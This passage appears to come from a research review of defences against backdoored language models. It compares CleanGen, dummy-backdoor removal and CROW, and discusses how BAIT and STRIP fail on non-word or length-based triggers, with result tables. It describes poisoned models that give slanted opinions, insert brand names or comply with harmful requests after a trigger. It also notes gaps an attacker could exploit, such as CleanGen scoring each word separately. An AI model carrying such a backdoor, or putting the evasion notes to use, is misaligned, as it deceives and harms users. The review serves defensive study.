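No probability can exceed 1, so CleanGen never replaces a word to which the reference model gives a probability above 1/20. An attacker could therefore build a slant from words that are plausible under both models. Three words, each 9 times as likely in the suspect model as in the reference model, would together be 729 times as likely, but CleanGen checks each word separately.

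Li and colleagues tested their method on slanted answers, a test missing from the BAIT paper. They used models poisoned by earlier researchers, including an Alpaca model that Yan, Yadav and colleagues had trained to express a chosen sentiment. Helpfulness is scored from 0 to 10.

| Planted behaviour | Success without defence | With CleanGen | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
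| Slanted opinions | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
| A brand name | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| A fixed line of code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

So most of the slanted answers must have contained some words to which the reference model assigned low probability. Replacing one of these words early in an answer may also change the rest, since later words depend on it. But the success rate counts whole answers and doesn't show whether the remaining ones were slightly more hostile than a clean model's.

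Simpler defences did worse on the slanted model. Fine-tuning on clean data left 26% of the attacks working. Pruning, which removes some of the weights, left 9% working but cut helpfulness from 5.1 to 3.2.

CleanGen isn't sensitive to its threshold. With any threshold from 5 to 50, between 1% and 4% of the slanted attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues also tried reference models with backdoors from other attackers, and at most 5% of the attacks succeeded. They didn't include the slanted model in that test.

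CleanGen is fairly fast because the reference model checks four tokens in one pass. Generation took 1.30 times as long as normal this way, compared with 1.85 times when tokens were checked one at a time. Longer batches were slower than batches of four because CleanGen has to discard everything after the first suspicious token.

### Planting one backdoor to remove another

CleanGen leaves the backdoor in place, so it has to run for as long as anyone uses the model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) try to remove the backdoor itself. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it with further training, which also weakens the unknown one.

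This works only if the two backdoors use similar internal machinery. To check, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger t changes the activations h in each layer, averaged over many prompts x:

change(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

The researchers planted pairs of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type, such as two nonsense strings, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers of different types, such as a nonsense string and a Shakespearean style, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8. They note that some of this similarity may reflect similar outputs.

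In a Llama model backdoored with an unknown nonsense trigger, the defender's own trigger, "BadMagic", succeeded 33% of the time before the defender had planted it, compared with 5% for requests with no trigger. The original backdoor apparently responded to odd strings in general.

The defender plants the dummy by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, along with examples of refusals so that the model stays safe when the trigger is absent. The defender then fine-tunes it on 200 requests with the same trigger, paired with refusals. The table gives averages over three unknown triggers: a nonsense string, a Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. GPT-4o rated quality from 0 to 10.

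| Model | Success before | Success after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 3.4% | 5.18 | 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.5% | 1.7% | 5.14 | 5.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.1% | 0.3% | 4.60 | 4.08 |

The paper reports no substantial loss of quality, but Mistral's score fell by about 11%. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal words, so the success rate doesn't measure how harmful the answers were.

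The harmful answers varied with the request, so the method doesn't depend on fixed wording. But in Iwahana and colleagues' "negative sentiment" task, tested on Mistral, the model puts the same short insult before every answer, so they didn't test a real slant. Removal cut the attack's success rate from 96–100% to at most 3%, while quality fell from about 4.6 to 4.0.

A larger obstacle is that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. A dummy backdoor that produced the insult did not reliably remove one that produced harmful answers. A defender worried about slanted opinions would have to guess the kind of slant and perhaps its target. A dummy that makes the model criticise one politician might weaken a backdoor that makes it criticise another, but there is less reason to expect it to weaken one that makes the model praise a company.

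### Smoothing the changes between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, offer a removal method that doesn't require knowing the attacker's goal. In a clean Llama-2-7B model, the vectors that represent the tokens changed smoothly from one layer to the next, but in a backdoored version, triggered inputs disrupted them. CROW fine-tunes the model to make these changes smaller, using the loss

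L = L_language + α · average of [1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)]

L_language is the usual loss on clean text, and hₗ is a token's vector after layer l. If two successive vectors point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero.

Because the defender has no triggered inputs to train on, the program slightly alters the input embeddings of each clean example in the direction that most increases the penalty, then trains the model to reduce that penalty. Min and colleagues used 100 clean examples, and training took less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

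The table compares CROW with ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, averaged over five attacks. GPT-4o-mini rated quality from 0 to 10.

| Model and planted behaviour | Success: no defence | Success: fine-tuning | Success: CROW | Quality: no defence | Quality: fine-tuning | Quality: CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
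| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

CROW removed far more of the backdoors than fine-tuning did, but its models wrote worse answers in every comparison. One refusal attack on Llama-2-13B still worked 25% of the time after CROW, so the paper's claim that the method consistently brings attack success below 5% is too strong.

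CROW's setting α is hard to choose without knowing the trigger. One refusal attack on Llama-2-7B still succeeded 19.6% of the time after CROW was applied, and Min and colleagues brought that below 3% by raising α. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how often it works, so they wouldn't know to raise α. Setting α too high also makes the model's answers worse.

"Sentiment" here probably also means the fixed insult rather than a slant, because Min and colleagues took their attacks from the same benchmark as Iwahana and colleagues, whose sentiment task uses that insult. CROW doesn't depend on finding particular words, so varied wording alone is no problem. But it relies on the trigger disrupting the model's layers, and Min and colleagues attribute that disruption to overfitting on a small poisoned set. A politician's name in an ordinary question, followed by a mildly critical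 answer, might disrupt the layers much less.

Iwahana and colleagues compared the two removal methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 2.0% |

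CROW hardly worked here, though it worked well in its own paper. A poor choice of α may partly explain the difference, or complying with a harmful request may disrupt the layers less than producing an unrelated insult does. The dummy method also had an advantage because it relied on knowledge of the attacker's goal. A defender who can't guess that goal could try CROW first, but its published success rates are not a guarantee.

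### Triggers that aren't words

Several attacks published in 2026 use triggers with no fixed words, such as the emotional style of a message or the model's own earlier answers, so a list of suspicious words can't detect them. Methods that examine outputs or retrain the model should work better. For removal, this is supported by the dummy backdoor's results on triggers based on Shakespearean style and sentence structure.

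Detection is less certain. Wen and colleagues ran BAIT on models with a backdoor that activates once the input reaches 90 tokens. It flagged none of them, either finding no target or producing an unrelated string. The planted output in their basic experiments was a short label, which may have left too few later tokens for BAIT to predict.

They also tried STRIP, an older method that mixes each input with random clean text and checks whether the model's first output token stays unusually constant. Mixing in text changes the input's length, so the test exposes the backdoor only if the mixtures reliably reach 90 tokens. With inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model looked almost the same as a clean one. Testing with longer prompts would have triggered the backdoor without any scanner.
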